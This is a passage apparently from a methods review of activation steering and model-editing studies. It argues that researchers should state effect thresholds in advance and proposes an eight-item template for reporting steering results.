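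Bas and Novak conclude that steering works for dispositions and fails where the model needs specific knowledge. This fits the earlier finding that steering matched prompting on broad targets but failed on narrow ones. The gaps for character types and public figures are so wide that steering would fail there even with a 20-point margin.

The two successes are less certain. Bas and Novak give no intervals, and each kind includes only about ten behaviors on average. If the difference between steering and prompting varies across ten behaviors with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 90% interval around 1.9 runs from about −10 to 13, so a five-point loss is still possible. The variation within a kind can be large, since steering beat prompting by more than 60 points on hallucination but did worse than prompted Llama on the psychopathic trait.

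The comparison also lacks unsteered scores, so a score of 90.8 could come from a large steering effect or from a model that already behaved that way. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found that some behaviors, such as diplomacy, already appear in unsteered replies, so steering adds little. Emotional and creative behaviors started low and changed a lot, but accuracy fell severely.

Side effects prevent any claim of control. Steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted ones averaged about 80 and 88. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20, and these averages cover all trials, so they may include results from strengths well past the useful range. But the losses in relevance and coherence aren't reported by kind of behavior, so even the personality vectors have not been shown to stay within an acceptable limit on damage.

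### Short verdicts on earlier results

A verdict is more informative if readers know whether another threshold would change it. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports this for the effects of five features of a hiring system. Four of the effects were small enough to fall within a margin of 0.05, but only two fell within a margin of 0.03. One of the other two missed the narrower margin by just 0.0004.

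The table applies the same check to results from earlier sections. The thresholds are assumptions for illustration.

| Result | Threshold assumed | Verdict | Would another reasonable threshold reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single edits tested by Yang and colleagues: 38.9% correct on QAEdit | More than half correct | Too small | Yes, 30% would. After 1,000 edits, the average of 9.3% fails both |
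| Refusal steering in free text, tested by Gao and colleagues: −0.13 out of 10 | A rise of 0.5 points | Too small | No. The 95% interval ends at 0.18 |
| Surprise steering by Diallo and colleagues: from 1.47 to 1.18 out of 7 | A rise of 0.5 points | Wrong direction | No |
| Difference in means on AxBench: 0.239, against 0.894 for prompting | Within 0.1 of the prompt | Far too low | Not for replacing a prompt. A threshold for merely adding some of the concept could |
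| Mean behavioral gain found by Raj: 0.124 | A rise of 0.05 in probability | Large enough | Yes, 0.15 would |

The editing verdict applies to the average, but methods differ widely. Llama 3 8B edited with ROME answered 69.1% of the QAEdit questions correctly, which would pass the threshold, while accuracy with GRACE stayed below 2% on all three models. A team choosing an editor should apply the threshold to each method separately.

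Raj's free-text test supports the refusal result, since steering toward refusal also failed to raise the average rating there. Surprise appears to be hard to steer toward in speech too. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a speech model steered toward surprise scored about 0.14 for surprise and 0.46 for happiness.

Whether Raj's gain counts as a success depends on the threshold and on how broad the claim is. In nine sycophancy tests with a clear gain on the original subject, the median vector kept 46.5% of that gain on a different subject. If the average gain of 0.124 shrank by the same proportion, it would be about 0.06, which exceeds a threshold of 0.05 but not one of 0.10.

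### If every threshold is arbitrary

These thresholds are sometimes arbitrary. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) uses a margin of 10 percentage points for success rates and acknowledges that its records contain no justification for it based on deployment costs or statistical power. A demanding threshold can also hide early progress. For example, requiring methods to match prompting would have hidden the progress made with difference in means.

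The usual reply is that leaving the threshold unstated sets it at zero, which is also a choice. In practice that threshold also shifts, because the smallest effect that counts as significant shrinks as the number of prompts grows. A lab with a larger budget can therefore run more prompts and claim success for a smaller effect, although users' needs haven't changed.

Researchers also apply higher thresholds informally, as Raval and colleagues did when they called a rival method's small shifts minimal. A stated threshold would make it easier to check whether they hold their own method to the same standard.

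This reply shows that leaving out a threshold doesn't avoid choosing one, but the reply can't justify any particular number. Zero is also a sensible reference for the modest claim that a score responds to the intervention. For larger claims, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) recommends justifying the threshold on practical, clinical or economic grounds before anyone sees the data. Those reasons can still be weak, but readers can dispute a cost estimate or a user survey more easily than an unstated standard.

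The choice of threshold often matters less than the objection implies. The off-track results at −12, −6 and 12 pass at any threshold up to 23 points, and the surprise result fails any threshold that requires an increase. Readers should know when the verdict does depend on the threshold.

The risk that explicit thresholds pose to early work is harder to dismiss, because reviewers could start rejecting papers whose effects fall below them. Reviewers should instead reject claims that go beyond the evidence.

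### A template for reporting

Several of the eight items in the template below follow practices from recent papers. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) sets its margin in advance, based on the intended use and in the units of the outcome. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the margin and sample size whenever it reports a negligible effect, and it warns about related test items. One of its tests used 195 probes from 75 prompts, and counting prompts instead of probes could raise the smallest detectable effect from 0.34 to as much as 0.54 standard deviations.

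*Making two action heads agree* (2026) reports the farthest limit of each interval next to its verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such limits as inconclusive when they are larger than any defensible threshold.

The right-hand column fills in the template for the off-track study at a strength of −6.

| Item to report | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. The claim, with the model, behavior and kind of prompt | Steering makes Llama 3.3 70B go off track much less often on requests with a mild conflict of values |
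| 2. The threshold, its reason and when it was set | 20 points, assumed for illustration after the results were known |
| 3. The scores without steering and with the best prompt | 40% without steering; no prompt tested for this purpose |
| 4. The effect, its 90% interval and the number of independent prompts | A fall of 36 points, 25 to 47 (23 to 49 at worst), on 50 requests |
| 5. The number and type of control vectors, and the spread of their effects | None for adding the vector |
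| 6. The number of prompts that changed each way | 18 to 20 as intended, 0 to 2 the other way |
| 7. Side effects, their margins and how broken replies count | Fluent according to the author; no other abilities tested and no margins set |
| 8. The verdict, and the thresholds at which it holds | Large enough for any threshold up to 23 points; control undecided |

Most of the gaps would take little work to fill. Testing twenty random vectors at this strength would take 1,000 more replies to the same requests, and testing a plain instruction would take 50. Jalal-Kamali had already collected 4,080 replies for the rest of the study.
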